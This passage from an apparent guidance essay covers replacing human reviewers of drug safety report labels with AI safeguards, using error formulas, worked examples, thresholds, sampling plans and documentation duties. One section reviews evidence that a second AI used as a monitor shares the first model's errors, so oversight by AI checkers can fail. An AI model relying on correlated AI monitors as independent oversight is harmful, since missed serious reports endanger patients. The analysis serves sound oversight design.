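The vial example also shows that the model's influence is lowered by independent evidence, not by a person's presence. The FDA relies on a measurement that is independent of the model. A specialist who reads each safety report and forms her own view also contributes independent evidence, but one who approves whatever label she sees contributes almost none. In the second case, the model's influence is already high, so removing the specialist would change the risk little.

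The vial camera's low rating is somewhat generous. A sample is good at detecting faults that affect the whole batch, such as a badly adjusted pump. But if one vial in a thousand is underfilled, a sample of 20 would contain no underfilled vials 98% of the time, so the plant depends on the camera to find them. A company that wants to replace its reviewer with a daily sample of safety reports should expect the same weakness.

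The company needs more evidence when the model risk is higher, because the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation for high-risk models. A higher model risk does not by itself rule out a use. The matrix sets no limit above which a risk is unacceptable, so the company has to set its own.

The FDA's device centre is considering a similar approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), rates risk by how independently the software acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the centre would treat software under continuous supervision by a clinician differently from software that acts entirely on its own. The discussion paper is not guidance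 and does not commit the FDA to anything, but it suggests that two parts of the agency approach the absence of a human reviewer in much the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a large company receives 100,000 safety reports a year, of which 20,000 are serious. Its model wrongly marks 2% of the serious reports, or 400, as non-serious. A specialist who checks the labels corrects 60% of these errors, or 240, leaving 160 instead of the 400 that would remain without a reviewer.

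The general formula is:

errors remaining = N × p × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of serious reports, p is the share of them that the model misses, and d is the reviewer detection rate, which the company measures by planting errors in normal work. Without a reviewer, d is zero. N must be 20,000, not the total of 100,000 reports, because only a serious report can be wrongly marked as non-serious. Using the total would give 2,000 errors instead of 400.

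Removing the reviewer multiplies the number of errors by 1/(1 − d), where d is the reviewer's detection rate. This factor does not depend on the model. It is 1.25 at a detection rate of 20%, 2.5 at 60% and 10 at 90%.

The model and the specialist together miss 0.8% of serious reports (2% × 0.4), so the model would have to miss no more than that to match the present process by itself. The next stage is to find measures that reduce the 400.

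The company can estimate how much time the review takes in the same way. If the model raises no false alarms, it marks 80,400 reports as non-serious, and the specialists must read all of them to find 240 errors. At five minutes each, that takes 6,700 hours, or about 28 hours for each error they correct. Q9 allows decision makers to weigh benefits, risks and resources, so this figure belongs in the assessment. Whether 28 hours is too much depends on which errors the specialists find.

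### What the formula hides

#### Mistakes that go together

An error remains only if the model makes it and the reviewer then misses it. Fault tree analysis, one of the tools in the European Medicines Agency's guideline, joins two such events with an "AND". Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if the second is the probability that the reviewer misses an error the model has already made. The company therefore needs the reviewer's detection rate for the model's errors rather than her general accuracy. A specialist who labels 95% of serious reports correctly when she works alone will probably catch far fewer than 95% of the model's errors, because the reports that the model gets wrong are often hard for her too.

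The mix of planted errors matters for the same reason. If she catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the harder ones, a test with equal numbers of both gives the 60% in the example. But if 300 of the model's 400 real errors are harder ones, she catches 90 of those and 90 of the other 100. Her true detection rate is then 45%, and 220 errors remain instead of 160, so the formula overstates the benefit of keeping her.

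The model's errors can also be related to each other. If the model made an average of 400 errors a year and each were independent, most years would have between about 360 and 440, spread across all products. But a model that does not recognise an unusual term for liver failure will miss every report that uses it. Twenty such reports about one new drug would hardly change the annual total of errors, but they could be the only early evidence that the drug damages the liver.

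#### Errors that differ in severity

The formula gives every error equal weight. According to the European Medicines Agency's guideline, a quantitative estimate is useful for one consequence at a time, so the company should divide its reports into groups and do the calculation separately for each. The hypothetical breakdown below has the same totals as before.

| Group | Serious reports | Model misses | Left with a reviewer | Left without one |
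|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established products | 16,000 | 240 (1.5%) | 120 | 240 |
| New products | 3,500 | 140 (4%) | 35 | 140 |
| Clinical trials | 500 | 20 (4%) | 5 | 20 |
| All | 20,000 | 400 (2%) | 160 | 400 |

Without the review, errors increase 2.5 times overall. They double for established products, whose side effects doctors mostly know, but quadruple for new products and clinical trials, where a late warning could do the most harm. The case for dropping the review is much stronger for established products. If the company dropped it only for those, 280 errors would remain.

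#### Uncertain inputs

Both p and d are estimates. If the model missed 20 of the 1,000 serious reports in the company's test, the 95% confidence interval for p is 1.3% to 3.1%. If the specialists caught 36 of 60 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for d is 47% to 71%.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left with a reviewer | 75 | 160 | 320 |
| Errors left without one | 260 | 400 | 610 |

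The first row combines the best or worst values of both inputs, so its range is wider than a 95% interval. The ranges overlap, so the company can't rule out that an unreviewed process with a good model would do better than a reviewed process with a bad one. But both rows depend on the same model, so the overlap doesn't show that the review makes no difference. Whatever the true p is, removing specialists who catch about half or more of the errors at least roughly doubles the number that remain.

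The inputs also change over time. If new report forms raised the model's miss rate from 2% to 5%, the errors left would rise from 160 to 400 with a reviewer and from 400 to 1,000 without one. The reviewer's corrections would rise from 240 to 600 a year, which would warn the company of the problem. The formula does not include the value of this warning, which the company would lose if it removed the reviewer.

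#### Errors that the reviewer adds

If the specialist also checks the reports that the model correctly marked as serious, she may downgrade some by mistake. With f as the share that she downgrades, the formula becomes:

errors remaining = N × p × (1 − d) + N × (1 − p) × f

If f is 0.5%, she adds 98 errors to the 160 she leaves, for a total of 258. The benefit of her review falls from 240 errors avoided to 142. A company that leaves out f therefore understates its case for removing her.

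### Why multiplied scores mislead

Instead of such a formula, many companies would score each possible failure for severity, occurrence and detectability, multiply the three scores, and accept any failure whose product falls below a fixed threshold. Q9 includes a tool of this kind, called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). The European Medicines Agency describes its output as a relative score for ranking failures. A team can use this ranking to decide which failures to deal with first, but not to decide whether any of them is acceptable.

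Multiplication causes trouble because the scores are labels for ranges and not quantities. Consider a company that uses scales from 1 to 5 and accepts any total up to 40. An occurrence score of 3 means that the model misses 1% to 5% of serious reports, and 2 means 0.1% to 1%. A detectability score of 3 means that a reviewer catches 50% to 80% of the errors, and 5 means that nobody checks. The company gives a missed serious report a severity of 4. It then improves its model slightly and removes the reviewer:

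| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 1.1% (score 3) | 0.9% (score 2) |
| Reviewer catches | 75% (score 3) | Nothing (score 5) |
| Severity | 4 | 4 |
| Total score | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 | 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 |
| Errors left among 20,000 serious reports | 55 | 180 |

The total score barely changes and stays within the limit, but the number of errors more than triples. The model improved only slightly, but this happened to be enough to give it a better score, which offset most of the effect of the reviewer's departure on the total.

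Multiplying the scores can also rank a trivial problem above a grave one. A missed death might score 5 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 5 for detectability, for a total of 25. A harmless event that the model marks as serious might score 2, 4 and 4, for a total of 32, so a team working down the list would address the harmless event first.

A subtler risk is counting the reviewer twice. Q9 notes that detection controls lower the probability of harm. If a team bases its occurrence score on the errors that reach the database today, that score already reflects the reviewer's work, and the detectability score counts it again. When the company removes her, it may update the detectability score but forget the occurrence score. The occurrence score should therefore be based on the model's errors before anyone checks them.

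Scores are still useful when a team has to sort, for example, 60 possible failures. Q9 also accepts words such as "high" and "low" if the team defines them in as much detail as possible, but it warns that badly designed scales make an assessment more subjective. For the few failures that determine whether a reviewer can be removed, the company should use estimated numbers of errors in each severity group instead of scores.

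### Setting the limit before seeing the result

Once a company knows that 400 errors would remain, it can truthfully say that the model labels 98% of serious reports correctly, that missed serious reports make up only 0.4% of all reports, or that the model would let through 2.5 times as many errors as the present process. A manager who wants to save 6,700 hours a year will probably prefer the first two descriptions. If the company chooses its limit at this point, it can choose one that the result already meets.

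CIOMS therefore wants companies to define acceptance criteria in advance and to take human performance into account. Q9 leaves the acceptable level to be decided case by case, so the company has to set its own limit. The obvious choice is the 160 errors that the present process leaves, in line with the "no decrease" clause of Annex 22. This limit is easy to defend because patients are already exposed to that risk, but it is lenient if the current reviewers are careless.

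It helps to add a limit for each severity group, independent of current performance. For clinical trials, the safety physicians might decide that more than five missed reports a year would be unacceptable, however many the reviewers miss today. A limit of zero would be useless, since no test could prove that a model meets it and no human process meets it either.

The company also has to decide which estimate to compare with the limit. A cautious rule is to use the high estimate for the new process and the central estimate for the old one, so that a small test counts against removing the reviewer. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses less than 0.8% of serious reports, the company would have to test it on 373 serious reports without a single miss. A model that really misses only 0.4% would fail that test almost four times in five. If the company instead used about 2,120 serious reports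 and allowed up to ten misses, the standard of proof would be the same, but the model would pass about three times in four.

Someone with the authority to reject the limits should approve them and date the approval before the test begins. Preferably, that person's budget should not benefit from the savings. Even within the limits, each serious report that misses its deadline can still be a violation, because under Q9 risk management does not replace the duty to comply with the rules.

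In the example, suppose the company had set limits of 160 errors in total, 35 for new products and five for clinical trials. Removing all review would exceed every limit, even on the central estimates. Removing it only for established products would meet the limits for new products and clinical trials, but the total of 280 errors would exceed the overall limit. The team might now argue, perhaps soundly, that the overall limit was a mistake because the extra errors all concern products whose side effects doctors know well. If the company changes the limit, it should treat the change as a new decision, give a reason based on the harm to patients, and keep the old limit and the failed result on record beside the new limit.

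## Choosing measures that do the reviewer's work

In the worked example, the software alone would miss 400 serious reports a year. The company had set a limit of 160, the number that get past its specialists today. To remove most of the review, it needs other measures that make up the difference and cover everything the specialists do. Besides catching wrong labels, a specialist notices when a document doesn't belong in the queue, such as an invoice or a letter in a language nobody tested the software on. She can hold back a result or raise the alarm if the software seems to have broken down. Occasionally she may also notice a pattern across several months of reports.

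| What the specialist does | Measures that can do it |
|---|---|
| Catches single wrong labels | Confidence thresholds, fixed rules, tests that use other evidence |
| Notices unsuitable inputs | Input checks |
| Stops the process or undoes a result | Automatic stops, reversible actions |
| Spots patterns across reports | Sampling after the fact, comparisons between groups |

### Sending the least certain labels to a person

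The company can have the software return "undecided" whenever its confidence score falls below a threshold, and send those cases to a specialist. Suppose the least certain 10% of the "non-serious" labels (8,040 of 80,400) include 280 of the 400 misses. A random 10% would include only about 40. If the specialist reads all 8,040 and catches 80% of the 280 misses, she corrects 224 and 176 of the original 400 remain.

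The 80% catch rate needs justification, because the specialists caught only 60% of errors when they read every report. The rate might rise because errors make up 3.5% of the new queue, compared with 0.5% of the old one, and a shorter queue leaves more time for each report. But the least certain reports may also be the hardest to judge, so the company has to plant errors in the new queue and measure the rate again. If it stayed at 60%, 232 errors would still be missed.

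At five minutes a report, the specialists would spend 670 hours a year on this queue instead of 6,700. That is about three hours for each error they correct, down from 28.

The other 120 misses have high confidence scores, so nobody would see them. To test the threshold, the company runs the model on reports with known correct labels and counts how many misses fall below the threshold. Its earlier test of 1,000 serious reports produced only 20 misses. If 14 of those fell below the threshold, the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so the company would need a larger test before relying on the 70% in the example.

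It also matters whether the company fixes the score or the percentage. If it always sends the lowest 10%, the workload stays the same even when the reports become harder, and more errors get through. With a fixed score, the queue grows, which is inconvenient but lets the company see that something has changed.

### When a confidence score can be trusted

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About one in 100 of the labels it assigns with 99% confidence should be wrong. If five in 100 are wrong, all of them still pass a 98% threshold, and the company has accepted five times the risk it expected. In the example, calibrated scores would imply an average error probability of about 3.5% in the specialist's queue and 0.17% outside it. The company can compare both figures with its test results, because PIC/S would have the system log a confidence score for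 each test output where applicable.

A fixed threshold reflects the actual chance of error only if the model is calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't make the threshold useful. Since 0.5% of the "non-serious" labels are wrong, a model that gave each of them a 0.5% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the errors. It would also have an excellent Brier score of 0.005, so the calibration measure ISPE recommends could make a useless threshold look good. The company also has to check that wrong labels tend to get lower confidence scores than correct ones.

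A model's confidence doesn't always track its accuracy. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, tested a language model that turned Japanese safety reports from the drug company GSK into English narratives. They measured the model's uncertainty about each word and averaged it over the narrative. Clinically accurate narratives tended to have higher uncertainty than inaccurate ones. One explanation they offer is that the model was more confident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong. Sending only narratives above an uncertainty threshold to a reviewer would therefore tend to catch the better ones and let the worse ones through. The result may not carry over to sorting software, because the model was small by current standards and a score averaged over words differs from a classifier's confidence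 in one label. But it shows that a company can't assume more confident outputs are more accurate.

Calibration can also fail in a subgroup while holding overall. Suppose a model labels 1,000 reports with 98% confidence each and gets 20 wrong, as that confidence predicts. If nine of the errors are in 900 English reports and 11 are in 100 Portuguese reports, the error rate is 1% for English and 11% for Portuguese. The company should therefore check calibration separately for each language and product group.

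With language models, there is also the question of whether the model should answer at all. CIOMS suggests having a model retrieve source documents before it answers, to guard against invented content. *Confident but unsupported*, on assessing liver injury caused by drugs, warns that a response can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. A model without access to such records may also treat a lack of evidence as reassurance. It would be a similar mistake to apply a "non-serious" label because the scanned text doesn't mention a hospital, if half the letter failed to scan.

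### Fixed rules for severe cases

Some serious errors are easy enough to define that a simple rule can check for them. Electronic safety reports have a structured field for each criterion of seriousness. A rule could change the label to "serious" if the reporter has filled in any of these fields, or if the text contains words such as "intensive care". It would run on every report about to enter the database as non-serious, including those the specialist has read.

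Suppose the rule catches half of the 176 misses that remain:

| | Specialist's queue | Unreviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Non-serious" labels | 8,040 | 72,360 | 80,400 |
| Missed by the model | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Left after the specialist | 56 | 120 | 176 |
| Left after the fixed rule | 28 | 60 | 88 |

The process now leaves 88 errors, compared with 160 under full review, although about 72,000 "non-serious" labels a year take effect without anyone checking them.

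Hakim and colleagues tested a comparable rule on their translations. It used dictionaries to find drug names and adverse events in the source and the translation, and raised an alarm if a term appeared in only one. In a random sample of 20 cases, it flagged every drug name the model had invented. Even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, that result would show only that the rule catches at least 86% of them. The rule missed some misspelled names when the drug also appeared spelled correctly. It raised many false alarms for adverse events, even in human translations, perhaps because event names contain so many ordinary words.

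A fixed rule handles only the wordings its author anticipated. A rule that looks for "hospital" misses a patient who "spent a week on the ward" and wrongly flags one who "did not need to go to hospital". If it flagged 1% of the non-serious reports, 800 of them would be handled urgently for no reason, though this is less harmful than missing a serious report.

The company should test the rule on errors that get past the other measures. A rule that catches half of all 400 misses might catch far less than half of the 176 that remain, because the specialist will already have corrected many of the obvious ones in her queue. However, the rule has to catch only 16 of the 176 for the process to match the present one. The company also has to repeat the test when it changes the model. The title of *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* indicates that the risk left by rules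 that supervise a clinical language model depends on both the model and how the organisation uses it.

Rules have one advantage over a reviewer, in that they can remove invented details before anyone reads them. Hakim and colleagues point out that this is better because a person who corrects such a detail may later remember it as true.

The figure of 88 depends on how many serious reports the model misses and how well each measure works. If the model misses 610 a year, the high estimate from the risk assessment, the same measures leave 134, which is still within the limit. Each measure could also do slightly worse than expected. If the threshold captures 60% of the misses, the specialist catches 70% of those and the rule catches 40% of all the misses that remain, 139 are left when the model misses 400, and 212 when it misses 610.

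The company had also set limits of 35 misses for new products and five for clinical trials. If the measures work equally well in every group, about 31 misses would remain for new products and four for trials, within both limits. That assumption is doubtful for new products, because the model was trained on few reports about them and may be wrong with high confidence. If the threshold caught only half of the misses for new products, 42 would remain, above the limit. The company could keep full review for new products and trials and use the other measures for established products, which make up most of the volume.

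### Checking the inputs

An input check stops documents that the software was not meant to process. Simple versions look for the wrong language, an unreadable attachment or a product that isn't on the approved list. Hakim and colleagues tried a more general method, which represents each document as a series of numbers and measures its distance from the most similar reports in the training data. A large distance suggests that the document is unsuitable.

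They tested the check by mixing 25 extraneous documents, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports, with 80 genuine ones. The check was useful but imperfect. Given one genuine and one extraneous document chosen at random, it scored the extraneous one higher about 80% of the time.

They suggest that such a check could automatically discard a document or flag it for review. In drug safety, flagging seems much better, because a strange-looking report may be the first description of a new side effect. The check also can't detect an ordinary-looking report whose meaning the model gets wrong, such as a familiar form with an unusual term for liver failure. A company can repeat the test with its own material, and should count both the genuine reports the check stops and the unsuitable ones it lets through.

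### Tests that use other evidence

Drug safety has few physical tests like the fill-volume measurement that backs up the vial camera, but the company could send each reporter an automatic message asking whether the patient went to hospital. The answer would be new information, so it could expose an error even if every reader of the original letter would make the same mistake.

Results from such tests arrive late, and some reporters never reply. Replies may be missing more often when the patient has died or moved to another hospital, the cases that matter most. The company can test the measure by sending the message for a set of reports it knows to be serious and counting how many replies would have corrected a wrong label.

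A physician who assesses the case later can also serve as a check, but only if catching wrong labels is part of her job. If the company wants to count her corrections as a safeguard, it has to write the check into her procedure and measure her detection rate with planted errors. The company should also tell her that nobody has checked the label before her.

### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could quickly check all 80,400 of the first one's labels, and CIOMS says that companies may consider AI models to help people monitor the main system. But evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the second AI would overlook many more of the first one's misses than it would if their errors were unrelated. If they were unrelated and each model missed 2% of serious reports, only eight of the first one's 400 misses would get past both.

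*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses in cases where they already had a trusted answer. They measured the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same cases. They then estimated how many independent judges a group was worth:

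effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. Ten judges built from five smaller, openly available models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The effective number measures the amount of independent evidence and doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

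For a company, the more useful figure is the share of one model's errors that another would catch. If both have the same error rate p, it is:

detection rate = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

With an error rate of 8% for each model and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, the second model catches about 40% of the first one's errors. If the same correlation applied to the sorting software, a second model that also missed 2% of serious reports would catch 172 of the 400 misses and leave 228. If the errors were independent, it would leave only eight. The correlation comes from a different task, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the assumption of independence, which companies rarely test.

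Buying the checker from another vendor may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from Google. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that models from the same developer are more alike, though the two studies used different models and measures. A retrained copy is no better, since two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

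When a leading model was paired with a smaller one, the correlation was only 0.07. At that level, a small model that is right 66% of the time would catch about 55% of the leading model's errors, more than another leading model would. But it would also disagree with about a third of the correct answers, and someone would have to resolve those disagreements.

Errors that pass a threshold are a particular concern because a second AI judge may repeat them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge, at grading against a written standard. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to high effort, and combining the judges in sequence brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may reflect unclear grading standards or disagreement among the human graders,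 and the data can't separate these causes from shared training.

A company that wants an AI checker should therefore test it on the first model's output and record how many known errors it catches and how many correct labels it disputes. The checker's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two counts. In use, disagreement between the two models is more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong, so the company could add the disputed reports to the specialist's queue. In medicines manufacture, a language model that checks critical outputs would probably fall under the same exclusion in draft Annex 22 as one that produces them, unless EMA changes the draft.

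AI can also help a person check without replacing them. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which pharmacists working with a language model detected serious harm 1.5 times as well as they did alone. It also cites a study in which six language models working with health records often missed mismatched patient identities. A fixed rule that compares two patient numbers would detect these mismatches better.

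### Stopping the process and undoing results

An automatic stop holds back the software's output when a measurement leaves a set range. The company could watch the share of reports labelled serious, which is normally 19.6%. With about 1,900 reports a week, this share will almost never fall below 16.9% by chance, so a stop set at that level would cause few false alarms.

It would also detect only a very large failure. If the model's miss rate rose from 2% to 5%, the share would fall to 19.0%, which looks like an ordinary week. The model would have to miss about 16% of serious reports before the share typically reached the limit. The specialist's corrections are a more sensitive signal. She normally makes about four a week, and at a miss rate of 5% she would make about 11 if the new errors also had low confidence scores.

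The company can test an automatic stop by feeding altered reports into a copy of the system and checking that it halts and alerts someone. The test should also cover how staff handle reports while the system is stopped, because the legal deadlines for serious reports still apply. Labelling 1,900 reports a week by hand takes about 160 hours, so the company has to keep the equivalent of four full-time specialists available. CIOMS wants the business continuity plan to cover AI components, especially in critical processes.

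Making results reversible limits the harm from errors that nobody stops. The company keeps the original report, records which version of the software labelled it and avoids any step that would make the label final. If it later learns that the model misses an unusual term for liver failure, it can search all 72,000 unreviewed reports for that term and correct the labels within a day. Correcting a label can't undo the harm a delay has already done to a patient, and it depends on someone discovering the error. The company can test the process by changing a few old labels and measuring how long the changes take to reach every database that received a copy.

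### How many outputs to sample

In sampling after the fact, a qualified person reads a random selection of the unreviewed labels to estimate how many errors there are. This corrects very few errors, since a sample of 1,500 would contain only one or two of the 60 unreviewed misses. Because the selection is random, it can also include confident errors that a threshold lets through.

A reasonable limit is 0.2%, the error rate of the present process, which leaves 160 errors among about 80,000 reports marked non-serious. If the true rate were 0.2%, the chance of finding no misses in n reports would be 0.998 to the power of n. This falls below 5% at 1,497 reports, so a sample of that size with no misses shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%.

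As with the test of the model itself, a good process will usually fail a plan that allows no misses. The 60 misses among 72,360 unreviewed labels are a rate of 0.083%, at which a sample of 1,497 is clean only 29% of the time. If the rule worked less evenly and all 88 remaining misses were among the unreviewed labels, the rate would be 0.12% and the chance only 16%. Larger samples that allow some misses are again fairer at the same 95% confidence:

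| Sample size (approx.) | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at 0.083% | Chance of passing at 0.12% | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,497 | 0 | 29% | 16% | 125 hours |
| 3,150 | 2 | 52% | 26% | 263 hours |
| 5,260 | 5 | 73% | 38% | 438 hours |
| 8,480 | 10 | 90% | 54% | 707 hours |

The largest plan and the specialist's queue together take about 1,380 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the time full review takes. The company has to choose the plan before it sees any results. If it starts with 1,497 reports, finds a miss and then keeps extending the sample until the numbers look acceptable, it no longer has 95% confidence.

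These figures assume that the people who read the sample find every error. If they find only 80% of errors, they will measure a true error rate of 0.2% as 0.16%, and the smallest plan will need 1,871 reports. It would help to have two people read each report independently. Using three AI models as readers would not triple the sample, because their errors are related. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a difference was significant when every judge's vote was counted separately but not when each case was counted once.

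A sample can also pass when there is a dangerous cluster of misses. Suppose 20 of the unreviewed misses concern liver failure under one new drug. A sample of 1,497 would include at least one of them only 34% of the time, and a sample of 8,480 would do so 92% of the time. But one miss would raise no alarm under a plan that allows ten. Someone therefore has to investigate the cause of every miss and search the other reports for the same cause. The company can also sample new products more heavily, as long as it calculates a separate rate for each group.

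CIOMS suggests starting with strict controls and then, as confidence grows, gradually checking less often, sampling fewer outputs or examining them in less depth. In the example, reading every label for the first six weeks would yield about as many reports as the largest plan, although six weeks can't represent a whole year of products and seasons. The company could then spread a smaller sample over the following months. If misses exceeded the number allowed, the company would no longer have shown that the rate is below 0.2%, and the specialists would go back to reading every "non-serious" label until the company knew why.

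## Writing the justification

By now the company has a legal analysis, a reviewer detection rate, a risk assessment and a set of tested measures, probably in separate files from different departments. The oversight justification combines their conclusions in one approved record. An inspector should be able to tell from that record alone which outputs go unreviewed, who decided this, what evidence they relied on, which limit they applied and which measures are in place.

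The record can be short. CIOMS wants companies to be able to retrieve the essential decisions in an AI system's life, including the reasons for departing from a plan, but expects them to document a development experiment only if its outcome affected how they evaluated or deployed the system. A justification can follow the same rule, giving each conclusion with its main figure and citing the version and date of the file that holds the details.

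### What each part contains

The justification starts with the intended use, because every later figure applies only to the inputs described there. CIOMS lists what a company should disclose about a model, including the inputs it accepts, its known limitations, whether it runs autonomously and what competence any person in or on the loop needs. A justification has to be more precise and name the outputs that nobody reads, such as "non-serious labels for established products above the confidence threshold". The intended use should also list exclusions, such as languages in which the company has not tested the model.

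For each law that might apply, the legal part gives a conclusion and the fact that supports it, for instance that the sorting software is not a medical device. If the company later adapted the software to advise doctors on treatment, that fact might no longer hold, and the record would show which conclusion to check again.

For the human baseline, the record includes the detection rate, the number and type of planted errors, the false alarms, and the time reviewers had for each output.

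The risk assessment needs only a summary that lists the expected errors in each severity group next to the limit for that group. Each limit must be approved before the first test result. For high-risk systems, Article 9(8) of the AI Act, as reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance.

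Each measure needs a test result and the name of the person who maintains it. CIOMS recommends reporting results for subsets of the data, or stating that there are none, and giving examples of correct and incorrect classifications. Two or three real misses are especially useful because they help a physician judge how a typical error would affect a patient. The model's own explanations are weaker evidence. CIOMS warns that a language model's stated reasons may be rationalisations after the fact, and suggests testing whether they are faithful before accepting them in an audit trail.

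A description of the residual risk includes the number of errors, the harm they could do, and how uncertain both are. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. Companies whose systems fall outside the high-risk class would benefit from applying the same test, because the overall risk can be acceptable even when a cluster of errors is dangerous. Accepting the risk is a decision, so the record also has to name the person who made it.

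The record should set measurable conditions for bringing back human review, and state who acts on them and how quickly. CIOMS points out that a company can often fix ordinary software immediately but may not be able to do the same with an AI system, and may need more human involvement in the meantime. A plan to "retrain the model if performance falls" is therefore incomplete unless it also covers the weeks before the new model is ready.

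### Who writes, challenges and approves it

CIOMS recommends a governance body with members from several departments. This group reviews the system and decides who is accountable in each phase of its life, including who signs the documentation before deployment. CIOMS wants a mixed group partly for segregation of duties, the principle that people should not check their own work. It does not assign the parts of a justification to particular roles, but one workable division is:

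| Part | Writes | Challenges | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and exclusions | System's owner | A current reviewer | Head of drug safety |
| Legal basis | Regulatory lawyer | Data protection officer | Head of legal affairs |
| Human baseline | Statistician outside the review team | The reviewers | Quality assurance |
| Risk assessment | Assessment team | Physician outside the project | Head of drug safety |
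| Measures and test results | System's owner and data scientist | Statistician | Quality assurance |
| Residual risk | Safety physician | Quality assurance | Head of drug safety |
| Conditions that bring review back | Head of the review team | System's owner | Head of drug safety |

The system's owner, the manager responsible for the software, has to write much of the record because few others know the system as well. But the owner has often proposed the software, chosen the assumptions behind its tests and promised the savings. If she alone approves the justification, she is judging her own assumptions. Even if she is honest, she may miss problems, because someone who has worked with a threshold for a year may no longer think to ask what gets past it.

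CIOMS would include the project's managers or sponsors in the governance body so that oversight gets enough resources, and would consider including the software vendor. All of them have useful knowledge but also an interest in the system going live, so it seems better to let them answer questions and leave the vote to others.

More signatures do not necessarily make the approval safer. If seven people sign the whole document, each may assume that someone else has checked the statistics. Each person should sign for a specific part, and one of them should also accept the overall risk. For the sorting software, the head of drug safety would accept it. In the EU, the company should also involve its qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who is legally responsible for its safety system. A small company without enough independent staff could hire an outside physician or statistician to challenge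 the baseline and the residual risk.

### What existing documents require

Several existing documents address part of this topic. They differ in whether a company must record that nobody reviews an output and whether it must explain why.

| Document | Recording that review is absent | Explaining why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Follows from the duty to assess oversight | Follows from the same duty |
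| Data protection impact assessment | Explicit in the authorities' guidelines | Follows from the duty to assess risk |
| CIOMS report | Explicit, not binding | Explicit, not binding |
| Oregon's form | No place for it | No place for it |

#### The AI Act's technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include an "assessment of the human oversight measures needed", accuracy figures for specific groups of people, reasons why the performance metrics are appropriate, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

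An assessment of which measures are "needed" should explain why they do not include a check on every output. This is an inference, because Annex IV does not mention the absence of review. Annex IV also applies to the provider, whereas the deployer is usually the one who decides to stop reading the outputs. AESIA advises deployers to keep one document that explains the system's level of autonomy and another that sets out the governance procedure for that level. It also describes oversight after the fact as "not particularly recommended" for high-risk uses. Although AESIA's guide is not binding, a Spanish deployer that relied on such oversight would therefore need to explain why its case is different.

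Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide. Makers of medical devices and other products under the laws in Section A of Annex I keep one set of documents for both the AI Act and product law. The sorting software is not high-risk, so its owner does not need an Annex IV file, but the Annex IV list is still useful for finding gaps.

#### The data protection impact assessment

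A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data creates for people and the safeguards against them. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes the European authorities' guidelines on automated decisions in its post *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under these guidelines, the organisation should use the assessment to "identify and record the degree of any human involvement" and the stage at which it takes place. If nobody is involved, the organisation has to record that. The guidelines do not specifically require a reason, but an assessment that found a high risk and gave no reason for having no human involvement would be hard to defend.

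In the UK, *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, from the data protection regulator (the ICO), treats solely automated decisions with significant effects as high-risk processing that needs an impact assessment. The ICO is revising this guidance because of the 2025 Act, but the draft replacement, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), still has a section on when organisations need an assessment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found many existing assessments too thin to meet the legal requirements.

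An impact assessment can't replace an oversight justification in drug safety. The assessment focuses on the people whose data the company uses, such as the patient in the report. But a wrong label mostly endangers other patients, who take the same medicine later and whose data the company may never hold.

#### The CIOMS grid

Of these sources, only CIOMS expressly requires a reason for having no person in or on the loop. It also lists what to document about risk management: the risk assessment, the test plan with its criteria and results, the planned measures, the criteria for stricter or lighter checks, the plans for reassessment, and the business continuity plan. The list mentions comparative assessments but not a measured detection rate for the reviewers, so a company could complete it without knowing how often its reviewers catch errors.

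CIOMS also provides a governance grid, a table in which a company records how it applies seven principles across five phases of a system's life. The principles include human oversight, transparency and data privacy. The phases are specification, development, sign-off before deployment, close monitoring just after deployment, and routine use. Each of the 35 cells holds a short note or a reference to a procedure, a log or an accountable person.

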